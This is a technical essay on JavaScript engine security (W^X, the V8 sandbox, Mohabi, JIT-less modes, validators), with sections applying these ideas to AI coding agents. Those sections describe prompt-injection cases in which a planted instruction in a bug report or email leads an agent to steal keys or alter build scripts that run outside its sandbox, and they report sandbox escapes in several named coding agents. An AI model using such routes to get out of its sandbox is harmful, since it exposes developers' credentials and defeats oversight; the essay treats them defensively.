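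Several engineers who commented on the plan had experience with validators. One had spent years on Native Client, an earlier Google system for running machine code safely in the browser, and warned that decoding x86 instructions is hard when an attacker may have chosen them. This engineer suggested a "validating assembler", which would take instructions in a simpler form, check them, and produce the machine code itself. The checker would not have to decode x86, which would reduce the risk of misreading instructions.

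A later comment on the document reported that V8 had implemented the protections for generated code and for the records about it, but not yet validation. In July 2026, Sharma and colleagues still described V8's validator as a future component. *SafeJIT* (2026) instead proves an engine's safety in advance, with a machine-checked theorem that holds for any script. However, its engine is a demonstrator much smaller than V8.

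### Where the browsers stand in 2026

Sharma and colleagues observe that browsers have been replacing the switching of memory pages between writable and executable with hardware features where those exist. How well a browser protects its generated code therefore depends partly on the computer it runs on.

| Engine | On Apple Silicon | On Intel and AMD processors |
|---|---|---|
| V8 (Chrome) | Per-thread switch between writable and executable | Page switching dropped by 2023; code for protection keys on Linux |
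| SpiderMonkey (Firefox) | Per-thread switch | No W^X in content processes since Firefox 116, with a partial exception on Macs |
| JavaScriptCore (Safari) | W^X enforced by hardware | Did not rely on page protection as of May 2024 |

Chrome's current protection is the hardest to determine. Chromium's *thread_isolation.cc* (2023) was still in version 139 in 2025, and it checks for Linux kernels on which protection keys did not work properly. Chrome can therefore use the keys on Linux, though a particular release may leave them off. If Windows still lacks support for the keys, most desktop Chrome users have neither page switching nor keys to protect generated code.

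According to a comment in Mozilla's source code, Firefox has a class that makes JIT memory writable for one thread on Apple Silicon and does nothing on other platforms except some debugging checks. Intel Macs lack this per-thread switch. After a request by haik in *Use MAP_JIT for all executable JIT pages for 10.14 Enhanced Runtime*, Firefox 123 began marking its JIT memory on Intel Macs with Apple's MAP_JIT flag and managing it with ordinary permission changes. Its compilers then no longer needed Apple's broader permission to execute unsigned memory.

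### Files that an agent writes and other programs run

Browser engineers designed these protections for memory, and applying them to an agent's files is an inference. But a project folder resembles a memory page that is both writable and executable. A coding agent has to write to the folder, which also contains build scripts, Git settings and editor configuration. Programs outside the agent's sandbox run these scripts and apply these settings with the developer's full permissions.

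Suppose a customer's bug report contains a planted instruction to steal access keys, and the agent that reads it runs in a sandbox that blocks network access and allows writes only to the project folder. The agent's own commands cannot send the keys anywhere. But the agent can change the build script without breaking any of the sandbox's rules, and the developer may later run that script from an ordinary terminal, with access to both the keys and the network.

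OpenAI's coding agent Codex protects some of the files involved. In its default mode, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can write to the current project and to temporary folders, but it must ask before writing elsewhere or using the network. Inside the project, three folders are read-only, along with everything in them:

- `.git`, which holds the project's history and Git settings. Sometimes `.git` is only a small file that points to the real folder, and Codex then protects that folder as well.
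- `.codex`, which holds configuration for Codex itself.
- `.agents`, another folder for agents.

Codex protects `.agents` and `.codex` only if they already exist as folders. Protecting `.codex` helps prevent an agent from rewriting its own restrictions, and V8's plan to make its security settings read-only serves the same purpose. Developers can also set tighter limits with the permission profiles described in OpenAI's *Permissions*, which combine rules for files with rules for network destinations and can limit edits to selected folders.

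Protected paths are a weaker defence than W^X because they work from a list of exceptions. Under W^X, the processor cannot execute a page until the engine makes it executable. Files have no equivalent default. A Python interpreter will run a script that the operating system has not marked as executable, and an editor may act on a settings file that looks like plain data. Whoever writes the list has to know every file that any program, including one the developer installs later, might treat as instructions.

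Lists of forbidden commands have a poor record for the same reason. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a test of 1,709 such lists collected from GitHub, in which between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Paths are easier to enumerate than commands, but the result is still a reason not to rely on any list of exceptions.

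A longer list would also get in the way of the agent's work. A developer who asks for a bug fix certainly wants the agent to edit source code that will run later, and may want it to edit the build script too. Strict W^X would forbid both.

It makes more sense to restrict where the new code runs. Anything the agent has written could be confined to its sandbox until the developer has reviewed it. One way to do this, inspired by dual mapping, is to have the agent write to one copy of the project and trusted programs read another, which changes only when the developer accepts the edits. Rashidi describes a related proposal called YoloFS, in which the file system stages an agent's changes and uses snapshots to correct mistakes. The review is still a weak point because a tired developer may accept a harmful edit.

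In July 2026, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel's *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* reported failures of this kind in the coding agents Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Cursor fixed a flaw in version 3.0.0, and OpenAI fixed one in Codex and paid a bounty. Google accepted both reports about Antigravity as valid but rated them less severe because the flaws were hard to exploit, and had not patched the flaws at the time. The researchers disagreed with that rating. An attack requires a developer to trust a malicious project, which they consider an everyday risk for people who use coding agents.

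### Checking one thing and using another

Page switching fails when another thread changes the code after the engine writes it but before it runs. This is an example of a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program checks something and then relies on the result after the thing has changed.

Agents have this problem on longer timescales. A coding agent may read a file, spend several minutes on other work, and then act on its old contents. A browser agent may choose a button on a page that changes before the click. *Mind the Gap*, covered in Rashidi's survey, built a set of 66 tasks to measure such errors. It tested three defences together: rewriting prompts, watching for changes, and combining tools so that less could happen between steps. They reduced the share of agent runs with these flaws only modestly, from 12% to 8%.

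A program can also act before the check has finished. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, prompts developers to confirm that they trust the folder when they open an unfamiliar project. Rashidi confirmed two flaws in this procedure, both now patched. Versions before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the developer answered. In versions before 2.0.65, a malicious project could obtain data, including the developer's Anthropic API keys, before the developer confirmed trust.

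The most reliable remedy is to run exactly the code that was checked. V8's plan does this by copying generated code into protected memory before validating it. For an agent's script, the equivalent would be to copy the approved version and any files it loads to a location the agent cannot write to, and run those copies.

Network access shows how hard this can be. When a developer has limited Codex to certain sites, Codex looks up a site's address before connecting and blocks the connection if the address belongs to a private network. But the site's name may lead to a different address by the time Codex connects. OpenAI acknowledges that the check reduces this risk without removing it, and that a complete solution would force the connection to use the checked address.

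V8's engineers want to limit write access to executable memory to as few stretches of code as possible, and to keep each one short. Many agents, by contrast, keep a permission long after the step that needed it. Rashidi summarises this fault as authorisation that is "checked once and trusted forever", and finds it in file access, tool registrations and installed plug-ins. PORTICO, one of the systems in the survey, gives an agent permissions that expire and withdraws them as soon as the subtask is complete. An agent that needed the network to install a library would lose network access before opening the customer's bug report.

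## Turning the compiler off or moving it to another process

Page permissions, protection keys and validators all leave the compiler in the same process as the attacker's script. If the compiler ran in another process, or not at all, the operating system could apply a much simpler rule and forbid the process that displays the page from ever creating machine code. Microsoft shipped a separate compiler process in 2017, and Microsoft, Apple and Google now offer modes that turn off some or all JIT compilation.

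### Splitting the engine in two

In *LOBOTOMY*, Jauernig, Neugschwandtner and colleagues built a prototype that splits Firefox 5's version of TraceMonkey into two processes, which share the memory that holds compiled code. Only the compiler's process can write to that memory, and only the executor's process can execute it. If an attacker fills the memory with chosen bytes by JIT spraying, then uses a bug in the compiler to jump to them, the jump fails because the compiler's process can't execute that memory.

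This protects against bugs on the compiler's side of the split. Jauernig and colleagues assumed that most exploitable bugs would be on that side because the compiler is more complex, and they measured many more distinct pieces of code running in the compiler than in the executor. They also left the interpreter and the language's built-in functions in the compiler's process, so the executor does little except run compiled code.

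This design required a lot of communication between the processes. Whenever compiled code calls a built-in function, control passes back to the compiler's process, and the function may run more script that needs compiling. The engine's state must also stay consistent across both processes. TraceMonkey's developers had not designed it for this, and a naive copy of the process soon went out of sync and could crash.

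Microsoft (2017) moved the JIT compiler in Edge, which then used the Chakra engine, into a separate process with its own sandbox and left the interpreter in the page's process. The compiler's process placed finished code in the memory of the page's process, which could run the code but not change it.

With the compiler gone, Microsoft could apply a Windows rule called Arbitrary Code Guard to the page's process. Under this rule, a process cannot make its existing code pages writable and can create new ones only from validly signed code. A companion rule, Code Integrity Guard, stops the process from loading unsigned program libraries from disk. Microsoft's reasoning was partly that these rules would make exploits more work to develop. Attackers build the stages of an exploit chain as reusable modules, and the later ones are usually machine code that the first one loads. If loading fails, attackers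 have to redesign those later modules.

Microsoft acknowledged several gaps. An attacker could still chain together fragments of signed code already in memory. Edge used Control Flow Guard, which restricts indirect calls, to make this harder, but had no equivalent protection for return addresses. Arbitrary Code Guard needed a 64-bit desktop computer with either a compatible graphics driver or software rendering. Some extensions, such as tools for typing in other writing systems, switched both rules off.

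### Project Zero's assessment and the end of the design

Working for Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws, Fratric (2018) examined the design in *Bypassing Mitigations by Attacking JIT Server in Microsoft Edge*. Fratric concluded that Arbitrary Code Guard is effective only with strong control-flow protection, and that attackers had plenty of ways around Edge's protection, so it was "business as usual (mostly)" for them.

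The compiler's process was also a large target. It accepted bytecode and other data from the page's process, which an attacker would already control. It could also create code when the page's process could not, which made it a potential confused deputy. Fratric found several flaws in it, which Microsoft fixed before publication, and recommended a stronger boundary between the two processes. In a summary of the work, Fratric expected any other browser that moved its compiler to a separate process to have similar problems.

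The design did not carry over when Edge changed engines. Modern Edge uses the same Chromium code as Chrome, so it runs V8 (Malwarebytes, *Edge’s Super Duper Secure Mode benchmarked*, 2021). Arbitrary Code Guard conflicts with V8's JIT compilers, according to The Record's *Microsoft announces new 'Super Duper Secure Mode' for Edge*, so Microsoft could restore it only where those compilers were off.

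Moving the whole engine to another process would avoid splitting its state, but Sharma and colleagues call this a "non-starter". The engine and the browser's DOM code call each other so often that turning every call into a message between processes would be far too slow. Their system, Mohabi, instead confines the engine within the renderer process.

### Browsing without a JIT compiler

In *Super Duper Secure Mode*, Norman (2021) proposed running Edge without JIT compilation. About 45% of the V8 vulnerabilities catalogued after 2019 involved the JIT compilers, and more than half of the Chrome exploits found in real attacks relied on a JIT bug. Turning the compilers off makes those bugs unreachable and allows protections that are incompatible with JIT compilation. Microsoft now calls the feature enhanced security mode. It disables JIT compilation and adds Arbitrary Code Guard and hardware-enforced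 stack protection, which covers the return addresses that Edge had left exposed in 2017.

Users can choose between two levels. Balanced turns JIT compilation off on sites they do not usually visit, and Strict turns it off everywhere. The Record reported that Norman thought the mode would have to be on by default "for it really to matter".

Apple's Lockdown Mode, introduced in 2022 for phones, computers and watches, disables JIT compilation in Safari unless the user exempts a trusted site. PortSwigger's *Browser adds defense in depth to prevent abuse of unpatched vulnerabilities* describes the mode's intended users as journalists, politicians and human rights activists, who may face targeted spyware. Android's Advanced Protection Mode "disables the JavaScript optimizer", according to wording that Sharma and colleagues quote. That may leave V8's simpler compilers running.

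How much a browser slows down without its JIT compilers depends on what it is doing. Sharma and colleagues measured a 53% lower Speedometer score in Firefox with the compilers off, so the same work took a little over twice as long. Scripts on their own slow down more, since SpiderMonkey's JIT compilers make JavaScript 3.5 to 7 times as fast. A web application also spends time on layout and drawing, which the compilers do not affect.

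Microsoft got a similar figure in its 2021 tests, with scores up to 58% lower on an older version of Speedometer. But according to Winaero, Microsoft also found that users rarely noticed a difference in everyday browsing. This is plausible because engines never compile most of the web's functions, though people who use heavy web applications all day would probably notice.

### The bugs that remain

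Turning the compilers off would have stopped 7 of the 12 exploits of Chrome's engine in 2025, according to the tracker that Sharma and colleagues cite. That share is close to Norman's figure from four years earlier. However, attackers chose those bugs while nearly every target had its compilers on. If most people turned the compilers off, attackers would presumably spend more time on the rest of the engine.

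If the compiler were turned off, attackers would find bugs in the interpreter. OtterSec's *Patch Gap to Mobile Renderer RCE* (2026) used a flaw in V8's bytecode interpreter to run code in the renderer process of Samsung's browser on a Galaxy S25. The flaw was already public because the phone shipped with a six-month-old version of V8.

Edge's secure mode also added a new target for attackers. V8 normally compiles WebAssembly to machine code, which Arbitrary Code Guard forbids, so Microsoft wrote a WebAssembly interpreter called DrumBrake so that pages using WebAssembly would still work. In *Enhanced Insecurity Mode*, Wang and Chen reported 23 flaws in DrumBrake that allowed remote code execution, meaning a web page could run code of its author's choice. The flaws included memory management mistakes, miscalculated stack positions and cases where the interpreter failed to stop when it should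 have. Microsoft has patched all 23. They are weak evidence about V8's much older JavaScript interpreter, but they suggest that interpreting code is not enough to make it safe.

Park, Dhondt and colleagues made a more general case against that idea in *NOJITSU*. An interpreter performs a fixed set of operations and checks bytecode before running it, so earlier researchers had treated it as safe by design. But the operations take their data from objects that stay writable while the script runs. Park and colleagues used a known memory bug in SpiderMonkey to alter some of those objects. An ordinary function call then caused the interpreter to call a system function that the script should never have reached. The attack needed no JIT compilation, so neither a separate compiler process nor a JIT-less mode would have prevented it.

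The NoJITsu defence divides the engine's memory by purpose, with separate regions for bytecode, compiled code, the compiler's working data, the script's objects and the tables that connect them. Memory protection keys then give each part of the engine only the access it needs. The average slowdown was 5%, much less than from turning the compilers off, but the defence requires processors that support the keys.

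### Giving an agent tools instead of code

The comparison with agents is an inference, because browser engineers did not design any of this for them. Agents already have one form of the separation that Microsoft had to build, because the model usually runs on its provider's servers and the code it writes runs elsewhere. Fratric's warning applies to any helper that works across that boundary. If a sandboxed script can make a program outside the sandbox fetch a page using the user's login, that program has to treat every request as if an attacker had sent it.

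The nearest equivalent to turning off JIT compilation is to give the agent a fixed set of tools and no way to run code. An agent that answers a shop's email might have tools to look up an order, issue a refund and send a reply. The model picks a tool and fills in the details, and the scaffold runs code a programmer wrote beforehand. If an email contains a planted instruction to collect access keys, the agent cannot follow it, because none of its tools can read files.

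The email's sender could still ask for a refund that the shop doesn't owe, or for another customer's address. Each tool would work correctly on the wrong data, much as SpiderMonkey's interpreter did in the NoJITsu attack. The shop therefore also needs limits inside the tools. For example, the lookup could return only the sender's own orders, and refunds above a certain amount could require a person's approval.

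Disabling a browser's JIT compiler makes pages slower but leaves them working, whereas an agent that cannot execute code can do only what its toolmakers foresaw. Developers of coding agents have mostly chosen not to accept that limit. Rombaut found between 0 and 37 tools in the 13 agents studied, but every agent that lets the model choose its own actions can execute code. The number of tools is therefore a poor guide to how restricted an agent is, since one general shell command can replace most other tools.

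Removing the shell would not stop a coding agent from running code it has written. The agent can edit the project's tests, so even a tool that only runs those tests will run whatever the agent puts in them.

Developers can also restrict the order of the agent's steps. Rombaut cites work from 2025 on Agentless, which always locates a bug, then writes candidate repairs, then ranks them. It matched or beat agents that were freer to choose their own steps on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from GitHub. Models have since become much better at long, open-ended work, so the result may not hold today.

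### The record of language-level sandboxes

A restricted interpreter is a compromise between fixed tools and a shell. It lets the model write loops and calculations but gives the program no direct access to files or the network. Developers often build one inside an existing language runtime, which is convenient, but the results have been poor.

The best-known example is vm2, a library for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside browsers. vm2 runs an untrusted script in the same process as the application and wraps the objects that pass between them. Researchers repeatedly found ways to escape the wrapping, so the maintainer discontinued vm2 in 2023. The maintainer later revived it, and further escapes followed. Relying on vm2 alone to contain an agent's code is a considerable risk, even with the latest version.

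JavaScript makes this kind of sandbox hard to build because its objects are linked. A script can usually get from an object to its prototype, which the object inherits from, and from there to the functions that created it. If even one of the application's objects reaches the script unwrapped, the script may be able to follow those links to everything the application can do. In April 2026, The Hacker News reported a flaw of this type in Terrarium, a Python sandbox from the AI company Cohere. The flaw, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, let code in the sandbox follow the prototype chain out and run commands as root, the most privileged user.

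WebAssembly has a better starting point, since a module can call only the outside functions that its host supplies. But when the host is a JavaScript program, this restriction does not fully contain the module. The WHY2025 conference talk *Escaping a misleading "sandbox"* demonstrated that a malicious module could use an obscure feature to run arbitrary JavaScript in the surrounding page without violating the specification.

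None of this rules out a small interpreter that never had file or network functions. Such an interpreter may suit agents better than it suits browsers. Unlike a JIT compiler, an interpreter produces no machine code, so one written in Rust would get the full benefit of Rust's checks. Many agent scripts are also short and spend their time waiting for files or websites, so slow execution matters less. The main loss would be libraries. An agent that analyses spreadsheets usually relies on numerical packages written in C, and adding those would bring back the risk of memory corruption. Given the record, it would be sensible to run any such interpreter inside a separate process or virtual machine too.

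### The pressure towards more code

But cost gives developers a reason to let agents run code, because one program can replace many tool calls. Suppose an agent has to find the unpaid bills among 200 invoices of 500 tokens each. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models process and providers charge for. With one tool call per invoice, every result stays in the model's input for the following calls, so the model processes about 10 million tokens of invoices in total, counting repeats. A ten-line program could read all 200 invoices and return a short list in a single call.

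Real agents narrow this gap by requesting several tools at once, and providers charge less for repeated input. Still, Rombaut cites measurements of a "token snowball effect" in coding agents, in which the input gets longer with each call because the scaffold keeps the whole conversation. To limit this growth, products such as Cloudflare's Code Mode have the model write a program that calls the tools.

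Code can also reduce the risk of prompt injection. If the program sorts the 200 invoices, the model never reads them, so an instruction planted in one is less likely to reach the model. Banning code would lose that benefit along with the savings.

Edge's Balanced setting turns the compiler off only on unfamiliar sites, and a similar compromise could work for agents. An agent could write programs freely while it works on a company's own records, then be limited to fixed tools once it has read a stranger's email. The scaffold would have to make that switch, because by then the model may be following the stranger's instructions.

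## Confining the engine's memory and checking the code it emits

Turning off V8's compilers would remove about half of its exploitable bugs. Groß (2025) warns in *JS Engine Security in 2025* that this would not halve the number of exploits, because an attacker needs only one working bug and new kinds keep replacing the old ones. Groß says most bugs in JavaScript engines before about 2017 were in the built-in functions. Later ones were in the optimising compilers, and from 2023 many were in WebAssembly, which had just gained objects and garbage collection. Constantin (2026), in *Google patches multiple Chrome bugs including a V8 flaw*, reported in September that attackers were exploiting another bug in V8.

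V8's engineers still fix these bugs, but they no longer want Chrome's security to depend on fixing all of them. They describe this as a shift from "compiler correctness to runtime containment". Chrome's security team has another reason to favour containment, because AI models are finding more bugs than before (Bawa, 2026, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*).

V8's engineers expect memory tagging, a hardware feature of some ARM processors, to achieve little in a JavaScript engine. Memory tagging gives each pointer and each piece of memory a small label and stops the program when the labels don't match. A script can work out the labels through side channels, which are indirect signals such as the time an operation takes. V8 also compresses its pointers, which leaves no room in them for a label.

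### An offset that cannot leave its region

Nearly all the bugs that attackers exploit in V8 first corrupt the heap that holds the script's objects. The V8 sandbox places this heap in a one-tebibyte region and is designed to keep the corruption inside that region.

Suppose a page loads a photograph into an array buffer, a block of raw memory that a script can read and write byte by byte. Without the sandbox, V8 describes the buffer with a small object that contains the buffer's address and size. An attacker who can corrupt this object can change the address, and ordinary array operations then read or write whatever is at the new address. With the sandbox, the object contains an offset, the buffer's distance from the start of the region, instead of the address.

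V8 keeps the offset in the top 40 bits of a 64-bit field. To find the buffer, it shifts the field right by 24 bits, which discards everything else, and adds the region's starting address, called the base. A 40-bit number lies between 0 and 2⁴⁰ − 1, so whatever the field contains,

base ≤ base + offset ≤ base + 2⁴⁰ − 1.

Since 2⁴⁰ bytes is one tebibyte, the result is always inside the region, and V8 does not have to detect tampering with the field. In Groß's diagram, the base is 0xA38000000000. If an attacker fills the field with ones, the shift leaves 0xFFFFFFFFFF and the sum is 0xA47FFFFFFFFF, the last byte of the region.

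The buffer's size also needs a limit, because a corrupted size could let the script access memory past the end of the region. V8 caps sizes at 32 GB and leaves the addresses just beyond the region empty, so an access that goes past the end crashes the process.

Some objects have to stay outside the region, such as the browser's own record of a button on the page. For these, the heap contains only an index into a table, which is also outside the region and holds each object's real address and type. Operating systems handle open files similarly, giving the program a small number and keeping the details in the kernel. An attacker can change the index, but V8 checks the entry's type, so the attacker should be able to swap an object only for another of the same type.

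The V8 engineers measured a slowdown from the sandbox of about 1% or less on Speedometer and JetStream. Converting an offset to an address takes a shift and an addition, and using the table takes one extra memory read. The sandbox needs a 64-bit processor because it reserves a tebibyte of address space, though it backs only a small part of that with memory.

The protection covers only writes to memory outside the region. Under the threat model in V8's documentation, an attacker can change anything inside the region at any moment and can also read memory outside it.

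### Why more than 150 bugs followed

Sharma and colleagues count more than 150 bugs in the V8 sandbox so far, few of them caused by errors in the arithmetic. V8's compilers, garbage collector and built-in functions work with memory outside the sandbox but constantly read data from inside it. Programmers wrote much of this code before the sandbox existed, when they had no reason to doubt that data.

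The V8 engineers give the example of a function that lists the names of an object's properties. It reads the total number of properties and creates a list of that length outside the region. It then copies in the names of the properties stored directly in the object, using a separate count. That count cannot normally exceed the total, so the programmer saw no need to compare the two. But both numbers are stored inside the region. If an attacker changes the total to 2 and leaves the other count at 10, the function writes eight names past the end of the list, in memory that the sandbox should protect.

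One of the real bugs affected deoptimization, V8's return from compiled code to the interpreter. This step depends on how many parameters the function takes, because they occupy space on the stack. V8 read this number from inside the region and used it without a check. If the number was corrupted, V8 removed the wrong amount from the stack, and the code that ran next treated one kind of value as another.

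Engineers can fix such a bug by adding the missing check or moving the data. V8 now keeps bytecode and deoptimization records in trusted space, a separate heap outside the region, and reaches them through another table.

The count of 150 reflects how hard people looked for bugs more than how often the sandbox fails. It includes bugs in parts that were still unfinished, and Google pays up to $20,000 for a good bypass. New bugs have become less frequent as development has progressed, although at least one bypass came from a real attack. V8's engineers also find the kind of bug somewhat reassuring, because a missing bounds check is an ordinary programming mistake. Rust or a hardened C++ library can prevent such mistakes, but not the compiler's logic errors.

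### Putting the whole engine inside

Mohabi, which Sharma and colleagues built for Firefox, puts the entire SpiderMonkey engine in a sandbox, including its compilers, its interpreters and most of its garbage collector. If Firefox had a bug like the one in V8's deoptimization code, the sandbox would contain both the faulty code and the damage.

Mohabi uses software-based fault isolation (SFI), which confines code to one memory region by adding checks to its memory accesses and jumps. It leaves addresses in the data and changes the instructions that use them, whereas the V8 sandbox removes the addresses from the data.

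The engine's memory region is 256 GiB, or 2³⁸ bytes, and begins at a multiple of its own size. Before each write, added instructions mask the address by keeping only its lowest 38 bits and adding the region's starting address. An address already in the region stays the same, and any other address is changed to one inside it. Masking therefore doesn't prevent stray writes, but it limits the damage to the engine's own data.

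Masking would be useless if an attacker could skip the mask by jumping straight to the write. JIT spraying showed that a jump may even land in the middle of an instruction. Mohabi divides the engine's code into 32-byte blocks, called bundles, and keeps each write in the same bundle as its mask. Before any jump to a computed address, it masks the address and clears the last five bits, making it a multiple of 32. The jump can then land only at the start of a bundle, so execution can reach a write only through its mask. SpiderMonkey's compilers used to mix numeric constants with the instructions. Mohabi moves many of these constants out of the code and puts the rest in bundles that begin with a one-byte halt instruction, so a jump to such a bundle stops the program.

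Sandboxed code also cannot make system calls. It has to call a small runtime outside the region, which allows only the calls that cannot undermine the sandbox.

Much of the work was separating SpiderMonkey from the browser. Firefox can call more than 2,000 functions in the engine, and scripts may need to call up to 15,700 functions in the browser. Firefox already generates most of the code connecting the two from formal descriptions of web features, so the team changed the generator instead of editing thousands of places by hand. Similarly, the compilers all produce machine code through one shared layer, so most of the masks could go there.

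### Checking code before it runs

The compilers that add the masks are inside the sandbox, where an attacker may have taken control of them. Mohabi therefore has a validator outside the sandbox. It decodes the machine code and confirms that every write has its mask, that computed jumps go to the start of a bundle, and that no instruction changes the registers holding the base and the mask. The validator doesn't need the original script or any information about the compiler.

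The validator proved useful before any attacker was involved, because early versions of Mohabi contained mistakes that its developers had missed:

- The compilers filled unused space after the code with zeros. On x86, two zero bytes form an instruction that writes to memory, and these writes had no mask. The developers now fill the space with an instruction that interrupts the program.
- In some places, a compiler bypassed the shared layer and emitted jumps directly, without masks.
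- When WebAssembly code recovered from an error, it restored the registers it had saved. These could include the one that held the sandbox's base, so untrusted code could have moved the sandbox.

Engines patch their code constantly, and another thread may alter a page while it is writable. The safe procedure is therefore to block further writes, recheck the whole page, and only then make it executable. Repeating this for every small patch doubled Mohabi's overhead.

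Mohabi avoids most of that work with its dual mapping, which keeps the writable view outside the sandbox. For each patch, the runtime disables execution of the page inside the sandbox, writes the new code through the outside view, validates the new part and re-enables execution. The engine never has write access, so the rest of the page hasn't changed since it was validated. This change made the overhead of updates negligible.

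Mohabi improves security mainly by reducing the amount of code that must be correct. In ordinary Firefox, an error anywhere in SpiderMonkey's 784,000 lines, or in the machine code it generates, may compromise the rest of the process. With Mohabi, about 11,000 lines must be correct: 6,200 in the runtime, 991 in the validator, about 3,200 for decoding x86 instructions (including a large lookup table), and 730 for the checks at the boundary with Firefox.

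### What Mohabi costs and what is missing

Mohabi lowered Firefox's Speedometer score by 24.43%, which means the same work took about 32% longer. JetStream fell by a similar amount. Masking the writes alone reduced performance by 6%, while protecting return addresses reduced it by 13%. The researchers tested on a single Linux computer with a 2023 version of Firefox, and they noticed no slowdown in everyday use of YouTube and Reddit.

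A loss of 24% is probably too much for a default setting. Mozilla gave up W^X in Firefox's content processes even though page loads were at most a few per cent faster without it. Mohabi looks more attractive for people who would otherwise turn the compilers off, since turning them off slows the engine far more and leaves the interpreter's bugs exposed.

Mohabi's boundary checks cover only part of the interface between SpiderMonkey and Firefox, however, and Sharma and colleagues call full coverage an open challenge. When a script asks for the width of an image, SpiderMonkey passes Firefox the address of the browser's image object, and a compromised engine could pass any address. Mohabi looks the address up in a table of valid objects and confirms that the object is an image. Where such a check is missing, Firefox could use bad data from the engine, as trusted programs do in the V8 sandbox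 bugs.

Sharma and colleagues expect their boundary to be easier to secure than V8's because a program generates much of the code along it. That is plausible, but outsiders have spent years attacking the V8 sandbox and have barely started attacking Mohabi. The researchers examined a few SpiderMonkey bugs that an AI model found after the prototype was finished, and concluded that Mohabi would have contained the memory corruption.

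### Earlier systems and Safari's approach

Researchers had put JavaScript engines in SFI sandboxes before. NaClJIT (2011) ran V8 inside Native Client, with a validator for the generated code. It slowed V8 by 51–60%, due to the extra checks, longer compilation and the time spent on validation. RockJIT (2014) restricted V8's jumps more precisely and prevented the engine from overwriting the records of permitted targets, for a slowdown of 14%. Both ran V8 without a browser, so their designers did not have to secure the thousands of calls between an engine and a browser. V8 also had a much simpler set of compilers at the time.

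Apple chose narrower restrictions for Safari. Its JITCage uses special hardware to stop generated code from making system calls or unsafe jumps, but does not limit which memory the code can reach. Safari also places array buffers and some other sensitive objects in their own memory regions. According to Sharma and colleagues, attackers have bypassed Safari's protections in several real exploit chains.

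| System | What it confines | Who or what checks generated code | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaClJIT | V8 without a browser | Validator | 51–60% |
| RockJIT | V8's jumps, and writes that could alter its jump records | Validator | 14% |
| JITCage (Safari) | Instructions and jumps in generated code | Hardware | Not reported |
| V8 sandbox (Chrome) | Corruption of V8's heap | No machine-code validator yet | About 1% |
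| Mohabi (Firefox prototype) | The whole of SpiderMonkey | Validator | About 24% |

The slowdowns come from different benchmarks and different decades, so only the large gaps between them mean much.

### V8's case for working in stages

Chrome's engineers turned on the V8 sandbox around 2022, long before it was complete, to learn whether it caused crashes and how fast it ran on real computers. Attackers also had to find ways past it, which gave the team early evidence about its weak points. In November 2025, Groß put the software version at "~v0.95", with most design problems solved and implementation mistakes remaining.

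As a next stage, *V8 Sandbox* (saelo, 2024) proposes using the processor to remove write access to most memory outside the region whenever the script's code is running. The software protections would stay in place, so the change could only make the sandbox stronger. Later, engineers could also move the garbage collector and the compilers inside, which would bring V8's boundary close to Mohabi's. saelo leaves open whether that is practical.

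Speed is the main obstacle. Script code calls the rest of the engine very often, and each call would need to change permissions twice, once on leaving and once on returning. Groß warns that one change with memory protection keys may take more than 100 processor cycles, five times the figure V8's engineers gave when they adopted the keys for WebAssembly. The team has since built a prototype with Intel's keys, and Groß expects more from a feature planned for future ARM processors.

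The sandbox also needs a way to check the code that the compilers emit. saelo's document classifies V8's compilers as trusted and their output as untrusted. Sharma and colleagues classify the output as trusted too, which seems closer to how the sandbox works today. If a compiler leaves out a mask, nothing stops the resulting code from writing outside the region, and several bypasses happened this way.

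V8's team has started by checking bytecode. Keeping bytecode in trusted space prevents an attacker from editing it, but V8's own bytecode compiler can still produce faulty bytecode. In one bug from 2025, the parser and the bytecode compiler computed different values for how many times a function could pause, so execution could resume at the wrong place in the bytecode, which was enough to bypass the sandbox. *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reports that by the end of that year the team had built a verifier to ensure that bytecode cannot corrupt memory outside the sandbox. Chrome will ship it "where performance allows".

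Sharma and colleagues doubt that adding protections one at a time will ever produce a sandbox that attackers cannot bypass. They may be right, but Chrome's users have had partial protection for about four years, with overhead that few of them could notice. Mohabi is still a prototype, and a browser maker that waited for the complete design would have left its users without even that partial protection.

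### The verifier in the Linux kernel

Linux has a well-known verifier for eBPF, a system that lets programs load small pieces of code into the kernel, for example to count or filter network traffic. A mistake in kernel code can compromise the whole computer, so the verifier examines each piece before the kernel accepts it. The kernel then usually compiles the code to machine code.

Unlike Mohabi's, this verifier follows the paths execution could take and tracks the range of values each register could hold. If a program reads position *n* of a ten-item array, the verifier has to establish that *n* is always between 0 and 9. The read can then run at full speed with no mask or bounds check.

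Like the eBPF verifier, an optimising JavaScript compiler relies on calculated value ranges when it removes a bounds check, and both have had bugs in that calculation. In 2020 and 2021, researchers found errors in how the verifier calculated ranges for 32-bit operations. These errors led it to accept programs that could read and write kernel memory outside their own data, which an ordinary user could exploit to take over the machine. Many Linux distributions now allow only privileged users to load eBPF programs, which reduces the verifier's exposure to hostile code.

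Mohabi's validator is easier to get right because it only has to find the mask in front of each write, not work out which address the write will use. It has 991 lines, while the eBPF verifier has well over 10,000. The tradeoff is that the code executes extra instructions every time it runs.

### Applying this to code that a model writes

The comparison with agents is again an inference. The most useful feature to borrow is that a validator checks code regardless of its source. It is hard to tell whether a model has followed a planted instruction, and a good checker would work without that information. Suppose a company's agent writes database queries for sales reports. A checker outside the agent could accept only queries that read from the sales tables, whichever model wrote them and whatever that model had read beforehand.

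The rule works because a query language is limited enough to analyse. A Python script is much harder to check because it can assemble a file name or a command while it runs. Mohabi's developers had a similar problem with addresses that a program computes as it runs, and they solved it by changing the code so that every address led somewhere harmless. A container does something comparable with files by giving the script its own view of the file system, in which every path the script builds leads to a file that the operator has chosen to include.

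A sandbox for an agent's scripts could also use the approach behind V8's tables. A script would hold only a label such as "sales database", while a program outside the sandbox keeps the password and makes the connection. A malicious script could still misuse the connection, but it could not steal the password and use it elsewhere.

A second language model used as the validator can detect suspicious code that no fixed rule covers, so it is worth having. But nobody can inspect a model the way they can inspect 991 lines of C. A comment in the code may also contain instructions aimed at the model, whereas comments don't affect the result of a fixed rule about database tables.

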